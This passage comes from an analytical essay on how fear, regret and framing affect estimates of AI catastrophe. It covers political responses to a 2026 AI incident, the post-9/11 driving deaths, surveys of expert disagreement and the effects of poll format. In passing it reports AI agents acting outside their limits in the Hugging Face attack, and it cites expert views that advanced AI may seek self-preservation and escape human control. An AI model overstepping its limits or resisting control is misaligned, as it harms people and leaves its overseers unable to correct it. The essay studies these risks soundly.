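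In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what people do. This complicates the test based on unchanged estimates. Suppose the director in the earlier example learns that AI is more dangerous than she thought, doubles her budget in response, and expects the extra money to bring the risk back down. She might put the risk at 5% both before and after, even though she acted on a higher estimate in between. Researchers should therefore ask for two estimates, one assuming the new measures go ahead and one assuming they don't.

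Amodei also asks every AI company to act as if the Hugging Face incident "had happened to them". He bases this partly on evidence that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. Treating the accident as their own might also make the danger feel closer to executives.

### The fear of losing to China

President Trump rejected the call the next day. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he acknowledged a need for some regulation but said that "whoever wins AI wins" and that he wanted to keep the US lead over China. He said critics were raising "things that won't happen". The Straits Times quotes other remarks in which he called the concern "a hoax" and said robots would not take over the world.

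The table compares the main arguments.

| Who | Mistake they want to avoid | What they say about likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal in 2023 | Acting too late, as with social media | No figure in his opening statement |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Needing to slow AI down and being unable to | "A real risk" of losing control |
| Amodei | Letting AI outrun safety work, but also losing its benefits or leaving it to authoritarian states | A highly destructive group of agents may be possible in 6–12 months |
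| Trump | Slowing down and losing the lead to China | The disasters that critics describe won't happen |

None of these arguments includes a statement about how its supporters expect to feel later, so calling them regret arguments is an interpretation. Someone could want to avoid each mistake in the table solely because of its consequences.

If Trump believes that the disasters won't happen, he would see only drawbacks in slowing down, which is enough to explain his refusal without fear. The affect heuristic could still have lowered his estimate of the risk if he likes AI or dislikes the people warning about it. Later that month the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It also reached an accord with the industry that, as Amodei notes, recommended steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators. If Trump's estimate hadn't changed, diplomacy and public pressure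 are likelier explanations for these moves than dread.

Amodei and Lifland, a critic who wants to go much further, differ less over China than the headlines suggest. Amodei says that any slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the US, and he supports restrictions on chip exports, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

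Regret could make a warning about China more persuasive than a warning about extinction, since people would be alive to regret losing the race. People would also survive Amodei's main example, an attack that takes over the internet. The minimax regret rule does not settle the dispute, because its recommendation depends on whether losing to China or losing control of AI is the worse mistake.

Fear of losing could also increase the danger the other side fears. One signatory of the July letter, Alex Zhao of OpenAI, was afraid that competition with China would lead governments to take excessive safety risks. If so, someone could hold both fears.

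David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that the companies' wish to slow down was not purely altruistic, because they could face huge legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He also accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals. Fear of legal claims is similar to politicians' fear of being blamed by voters. If it explains the companies' caution, they would worry less about harms for which nobody could sue them.

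Axios explains that each company might be safer if all of them slowed down together, but a company that slowed down alone could lose the race without making anyone much safer. Frightened executives might therefore keep going too, so a company's failure to slow down doesn't show that its leaders are calm.

A legislator's past record can help show whether an event changed their position. In September 2026, a letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website called recent behaviour by AI models "a warning shot" and urged companies to coordinate a slower pace. Its signatories described themselves as the lead lawmakers behind the three strongest state laws on advanced AI. They had already supported regulation, so alarm at these incidents can't explain their original support, though it may explain why they now wanted companies to go further.

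### Studies of officials

Surveys can reach officials who never write essays. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports two survey waves, from 2022 and 2023. It identifies only one earlier study of what US policymakers think about AI, a survey of 690 local officials by Horowitz and Khan. Like the public, the officials in that earlier survey were both optimistic and pessimistic, and their approval of AI depended heavily on its use, such as in self-driving cars or automated surgery. The questions focused on adopting such technologies, so the answers provide little evidence of how officials would respond to a possible catastrophe. Local officials also don't decide whether the country slows AI down.

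Experiments on topics other than AI give some reason to expect politicians to have the same biases as everyone else. In a 2018 study, Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and compared their choices with those of non-politicians. The politicians were more inclined to persist with a failing project because of what it had already cost, and to keep whichever policy the researchers presented as the current one. Their willingness to take risks also depended strongly on whether the researchers described the same outcomes as gains or losses.

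These tasks had nothing to do with AI, and choosing in an experiment is easier than choosing in office, which also involves advisers and voters. If the results carry over, attachment to current policy would favour opponents of a new slowdown. Describing outcomes as losses could help either side, since supporters of a slowdown warn of losing control and opponents warn of losing to China.

### What funders say about their reasons

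Large foundations are more likely than politicians to publish probabilities. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made AI risk a priority in 2016. Holden Karnofsky, who then led it, estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. His estimate was a forecast of when the technology might arrive, not of how likely it was to cause a disaster, but later evidence could change it.

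The foundation also said that year that it would fund work more than 90% likely to fail if success would be valuable enough. Someone mainly trying to avoid regret over wasted grants would be unlikely to adopt that policy. Someone who would regret missing a rare success might adopt it, but so might someone who only calculates expected value. The policy may also protect staff from blame when grants fail, because the foundation has already said that most of them may.

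Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. We can't tell from these actions alone whether anticipated regret influenced him. He may have invested because he expected to regret leaving AI to less careful people, and signed the letter because he expected to regret helping to speed AI up. He could equally have believed that both actions would reduce the risk, or have changed his mind between them.

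Individual donors have written more openly about regret. One gave small amounts to organisations concerned with humanity's long-term future between 2014 and 2017, before a large foundation began funding them, and later regretted not giving more. This donor had kept savings in case of unemployment but never became unemployed, and admitted that hindsight might be distorting this judgment. Another donor regretted supporting an environmental group whose opposition to nuclear power may have increased the use of fossil fuels. Others wished they had given sooner, or had spread their gifts across more causes.

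These are regrets about past gifts, not regrets anticipated before giving, and people who answer a question about regrets are presumably more likely to have some. Still, the regrets concern missed opportunities and badly chosen charities, and no donor mentioned failing to prevent a disaster. That fits Jhunjhunwala's evidence that regret can make donors choose charities more carefully.

Funders also publish selectively. Staff usually write up the reasons for a grant after deciding to make it, and for readers who expect careful reasoning. To those readers, an estimated probability of 10% looks more respectable than "this keeps me awake at night", even if both influenced the decision. A charity appealing to the public has the opposite incentive. The same donor could therefore seem driven by probability in a grant report and by dread in a fundraising letter.

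## When feeling distorts the size of a risk

A funder who worries a lot about AI may still estimate the risk correctly. Her worry distorts her estimate only if it changes the estimate without having any bearing on how likely or how large the harm is. News of a real accident is evidence about the risk, so someone who is frightened by it and raises her estimate is mistaken only if she raises it more than the accident justifies.

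To show that a feeling has distorted someone's estimate of a risk, a researcher needs an independent standard, which a record of past harm can provide. Without one, she can still look for answers that contradict each other, such as a higher chance of extinction within ten years than within fifty. A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong even if nobody knows the true chance, but it doesn't show that a feeling caused the error.

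### Road deaths after September 2001

After hijackers crashed four airliners on 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) argued that some of them drove instead, and that about 1,600 people died on the roads as a result. He called the attacks a "dread risk", meaning an unlikely event that kills many people at once. The term describes the event rather than people's feelings, which he did not measure.

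This case is useful because driving and flying have known death rates. A nonstop flight carried about the same risk of death as driving 12 miles, so more hijackings would have had to make flying about 25 times as dangerous before a 300-mile drive became the safer choice.

Gigerenzer compared the number of fatal crashes in each month with the average for that month from 1996 to 2000, plus nine, because early 2001 had run slightly above the average. Over the next year, the excess was

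317 (October to December 2001) + 1,188 (January to September 2002) = 1,505 fatal crashes

At an average of 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, the 1,505 crashes killed about 1,595 people. That is roughly six times the 256 passengers who died on the four planes.

The excess was about 125 crashes a month, compared with a usual total of 2,500 to 3,500. In the previous five years, a given month's largest deviation from its average was typically about 115 crashes. One month with such an excess would have meant little, but all twelve were above the baseline. Traffic followed the same pattern. On rural interstates, where people make long trips, driving had been growing by 1% a year, but it grew by 5.2% in the three months after the attacks. A year later, driving and crashes were both back to normal.

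Other estimates are quite different. In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) adjusted for time trends, weather and road conditions. They attributed 327 driving deaths a month in late 2001 to the attacks, or nearly 1,000 in three months, and as many as 2,300 in all. Gigerenzer's first analysis, in 2004, had put the three-month figure at 353.

*Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) describes a 2009 critique by Su and colleagues, who doubted that people had switched to driving at all. American driving grew by an average of 2.91% a year between 1970 and 2004, so growth of about 2.9% in late 2001 was normal, and the slower growth before the attacks was unusual. Su and colleagues found no significant national rise in road deaths, but deaths did rise in the Northeast, near the attacks, as did citations for driving under the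 influence of drink or drugs. They concluded that stress had made people drive worse, which would mean that fear caused deaths without leading anyone to misjudge a risk.

Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with figures for each state. Monthly driving rose by 27.2 miles per person in late 2001, compared with an average rise of 9.9 miles in the same months of the previous five years. Driving rose most in states with many highways and cars, and traffic deaths rose where driving rose, including in states far from New York. These figures are good evidence against the claim that nobody switched from flying to driving, although stress could still have contributed to the deaths.

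The rise in road deaths after September 11 doesn't show why people switched from flying to driving. Schneier on Security's *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (2013) quotes an estimate that airport security causes 500 or more extra road deaths a year, because delays and added costs lead people to drive short trips instead of flying. People can switch for these reasons without being afraid. Nobody has shown that the people who died would otherwise have flown, and inferring what individuals did from national totals risks an error known as the ecological fallacy. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, a response to Gigerenzer's 2004 article of the same main title, asks whether he made this error.

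Bombings in Europe suggest that the harm done by fear depends on what people do instead of the thing they fear. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they also drove less, and road deaths fell. After the London bombings of 2005, people made 7.1% fewer Underground journeys than expected and 10.6% more bicycle journeys. Ayton and colleagues estimate that there were 214 more cycling casualties than expected in the second half of the year, a rise of 15.4%. Casualties were already 35 above the prediction in the first half, before the attacks, so the attacks probably account for somewhat fewer than 214.

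The American evidence is still the best available that a frightening event led people to choose a greater danger over a smaller one. But even with exact counts of deaths and miles, researchers' estimates of the effect differ by a factor of about three, and they disagree about how much of it was due to fear.

### Experts as a substitute for records

No one can do Gigerenzer's calculation for an AI catastrophe. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such an event has no reference class, meaning no set of similar past events to take a frequency from. Expert opinion is a poor substitute because experts disagree so widely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, contrasts the well-known AI researchers Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun,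 who considers it effectively zero.

Field surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI to find out what explains such differences. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
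| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The experts' answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to think future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could switch them off. Others saw it as an agent that people might fail to control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The two groups disagreed about how machines will behave, and a person could hold either view calmly.

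The least concerned experts also knew the least about AI safety. Of the whole group, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems would seek things like self-preservation whatever their final goals. Field takes this as a sign that basic safety concepts need to be explained better. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so the worry may have come first. The sample is also weak, because only 10% of those invited took part and it included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

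Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. Holding both views is reasonable for someone who thinks the risk is 2% and often meets people who put it at 50%.

Debate doesn't seem to close the gap either. A 2022 tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side moved much over four months of discussion, even with incentives to share their best arguments.

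Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, since nobody would be around to hold them to a forecast for 2100. They note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If they are right, these forecasts were distorted, though not necessarily by emotion. But someone who expects the danger to come from much more capable systems would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later. Track records can't show which explanation is right, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* found no correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk.

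So when the calm man says 20% and a superforecaster says 0.38%, the difference doesn't show that anything irrelevant affected either estimate.

### Disasters that arouse too little feeling

Vivid images fed the fear that followed the 2001 attacks, but there are no such images of a disaster that has never happened. Jonathan Wiener, a legal scholar, thinks this is one reason people neglect such disasters. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) starts from the more familiar tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains by using up something shared, such as a fishery. Societies can learn from experience to stop this, because they see the fish disappear. They can't learn that way from a rare catastrophe, and certainly not from one that nobody survives.

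Wiener gives three reasons for neglect. The first is the "unavailability heuristic": people judge an event more likely if examples come easily to mind, so a risk with no examples seems small. The second is "mass numbing", which means that feeling doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims, so a billion deaths don't feel a thousand times worse than a million. The third, "underdeterrence", concerns law more than psychology. A company that might cause a global disaster can't pay for the damage, and there may be no court left to make it pay, so the threat of being sued does little to make it careful.

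The argument is plausible for AI, but the first reason has become less clear-cut. Films have shown people hostile machines for decades, and the Hugging Face attack of 2026 provided a real example of AI agents acting outside their limits. Examples like this may make people worry mostly about hacking, because they can now picture it. Wiener also warns that precautions against a rare disaster can create other serious risks, as when Americans drove to avoid flying.

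Mass numbing raises the question of whether people treat extinction as worse than a disaster that kills almost everyone. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, 2019) describes experiments Schubert ran with Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, in which people compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. The philosopher Derek Parfit had proposed a similar comparison, with 99% in place of 80%. He thought the step from 99% to extinction was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 99%, because extinction also destroys the whole future, and he predicted that most people would disagree.

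He was right. A large majority thought the difference between no catastrophe and 80% of people dead was bigger than the difference between 80% and 100%. Counting deaths gives the same answer, so this is not numbness to numbers. With eight billion people alive, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second kills another 1.6 billion. The second is worse only if the future that extinction prevents is worth more than the difference of 4.8 billion lives.

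Their answers changed easily, though. Some participants were reminded to consider the long-term consequences and told that people can recover from a catastrophe that kills 80% but not from one that kills everyone. Significantly more of them judged the step to extinction to be worse, although they could have worked out everything in the reminder from the question. When the description added that the future would be extraordinarily long and good if humanity survived, a clear majority thought extinction was the worse step. A better future makes extinction a greater loss, so this second change is not a sign of distortion.

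Schubert's explanation is that people focus on the immediate harm unless something directs them to the long term. That concerns attention, and the experiments don't show that stronger feelings would have changed people's answers. Someone picturing 6.4 billion deaths might well feel so strongly about them that they barely consider the lost future.

### Checks that need no true probability

The reminder experiment shows how to look for errors without knowing the right answer. A researcher can change one thing and see whether judgements change as they should.

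| What the researcher changes | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Probability of the disaster | People should pay or do more to prevent a likelier one |
| Number of victims | A larger disaster should matter more |
| Time horizon | The chance over fifty years should be at least the chance over ten |
| Format of the question | Nothing |

The experiments on electric shocks and arsenic found that people often respond much less to probability than they should. The most dramatic result is about format.

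After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Answering in percentages, they gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed respondents from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median answer was 1 in 30 million.

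Two per cent is 1 in 50, so the estimate fell by a factor of 600,000. An earlier survey of Americans by the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) found a median of about 15% for the same event, although the most common answer was about 1%. The table shows what each median would imply for a population of eight billion, and for the value of safety under Jones's simple multiplication.

| Median estimate | Expected deaths | Worth paying per person to remove the risk |
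|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.2 billion | $1.5 million |
| 2% | 160 million | $200,000 |
| 1 in 30 million | about 270 | 33 cents |

The examples probably lowered the second set of estimates, since anyone who thinks extinction by AI is less likely than death by lightning has to write a number above 300,000. But the percentage format may have raised the first set, because people rarely use percentages below 1, and few would type 0.000003%. A study could measure how much each contributed by giving one group percentages with the lightning example, and another group "1 in X" with only everyday examples such as rolling a die.

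In the comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an institute employee wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already had views and the superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that even a much smaller effect could change an expert's estimate a thousandfold.

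In one survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from humans failing to control AI was 10%, while the median for extinction from AI for any reason was 5%. The respondents weren't necessarily inconsistent, because different people answered the two questions, which also didn't cover exactly the same outcomes. A gap between 5% and 10% in such surveys may therefore mean very little.

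*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), a post written with the institute, explains why people's estimates of small probabilities are so unstable. People usually treat a very unlikely event as if it couldn't happen, but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. Asking about a risk can therefore raise the estimate people give. The institute planned to try asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning.

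The follow-up didn't try to change how anyone felt, so its results aren't evidence that fear distorts estimates. But they limit what other studies can show. If a frightening article raises the average estimate from 2% to 4%, that increase is tiny compared with the effect of changing the answer box. And if the frightened woman's 1% would turn into one in a million on a different form, and she would be just as afraid, then it is misleading to say that she neglects the probability, because she may never have had one in mind.

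People do better with time horizons, correctly rating extinction from AI as more likely over longer periods. From a poll of 2,444 US adults in April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of the population thought it at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. In a YouGov poll from about the same time, which set no time limit, 44% called it very or somewhat likely. But it is easy to give consistent answers when the ten-year and fifty-year questions appear together, and the YouGov poll used different answer labels as well as a different period.

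### Saying it is likely and not worrying

The 2023 poll is also the best evidence on whether people who expect disaster worry about it. Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI, whereas YouGov had asked about concern. Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all, 21% a fair amount, and less than 10% a lot or more.

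The poll's figures don't show that people feel far too little about AI risk, even when set beside a median extinction estimate of 15%. About 28% worried at least a fair amount, which is more than the 22% who thought extinction at least moderately likely within fifty years. The worry question also covered every harm from AI. People who expected AI to do more harm than good worried much more, and this link was stronger than the one between worry and expecting extinction. To find a gap between belief and worry, one would need to know how many of the 22% were among the 28%.

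No amount of daily worry is obviously right for a 15% risk. Everyone will die, yet most people get through the day without thinking about it. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that it had no comparison with how much people worry about other things.

The poll does show that people can support policy without much worry. In it, 51% of adults supported a pause on some AI research and 70% supported regulation by a federal agency, but only 28% worried a fair amount or more. So at least 23% of adults supported a pause, and at least 42% supported regulation, while worrying little or not at all. People who worried more were more likely to support a pause, so worry may still matter.

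No later poll seems to have repeated the question about daily worry. In 2024, Rethink Priorities still concluded from other polling that the public was much less concerned about AI than about nuclear weapons or climate change. The incidents and public warnings of 2026 may since have changed how often people think about AI.

Low worry could also be a sign of helplessness. People may believe the danger is real but not dwell on it because they can't see anything they could do about it. Rethink Priorities similarly suggests that people may worry more about losing a job because they have some control over how they adapt. If so, low worry isn't a distortion, because it doesn't change their estimate of the risk. It may even be sensible, since worry that changes nothing only makes a person unhappy.

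Helplessness probably explains some people's calm, but the evidence is thin. People who thought extinction more likely were also more likely to support a pause, which would make little sense if they thought nothing could help. Still, supporting a pause in a poll takes no effort, so they may not have had much hope for it. The format result favours a simpler explanation, that many people don't really believe the percentages they give. Someone whose estimate changes from 2% to 1 in 30 million with the answer format has no firm belief about the risk, so helplessness isn't needed to explain their calm.

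A survey could separate these explanations by asking each person to estimate the risk in both formats and say how much they worry and whether anything could reduce the risk. People whose estimates fall sharply in the second format probably didn't believe the first. If helplessness explains why some people give a high figure both times but stay calm, most of those calm people will say that nothing can be done. If the calm man writes both "20%" and "1 in 5", thinks that regulation would work, and still feels nothing, neither disbelief nor helplessness explains his calm, and Wiener's account becomes much more persuasive.
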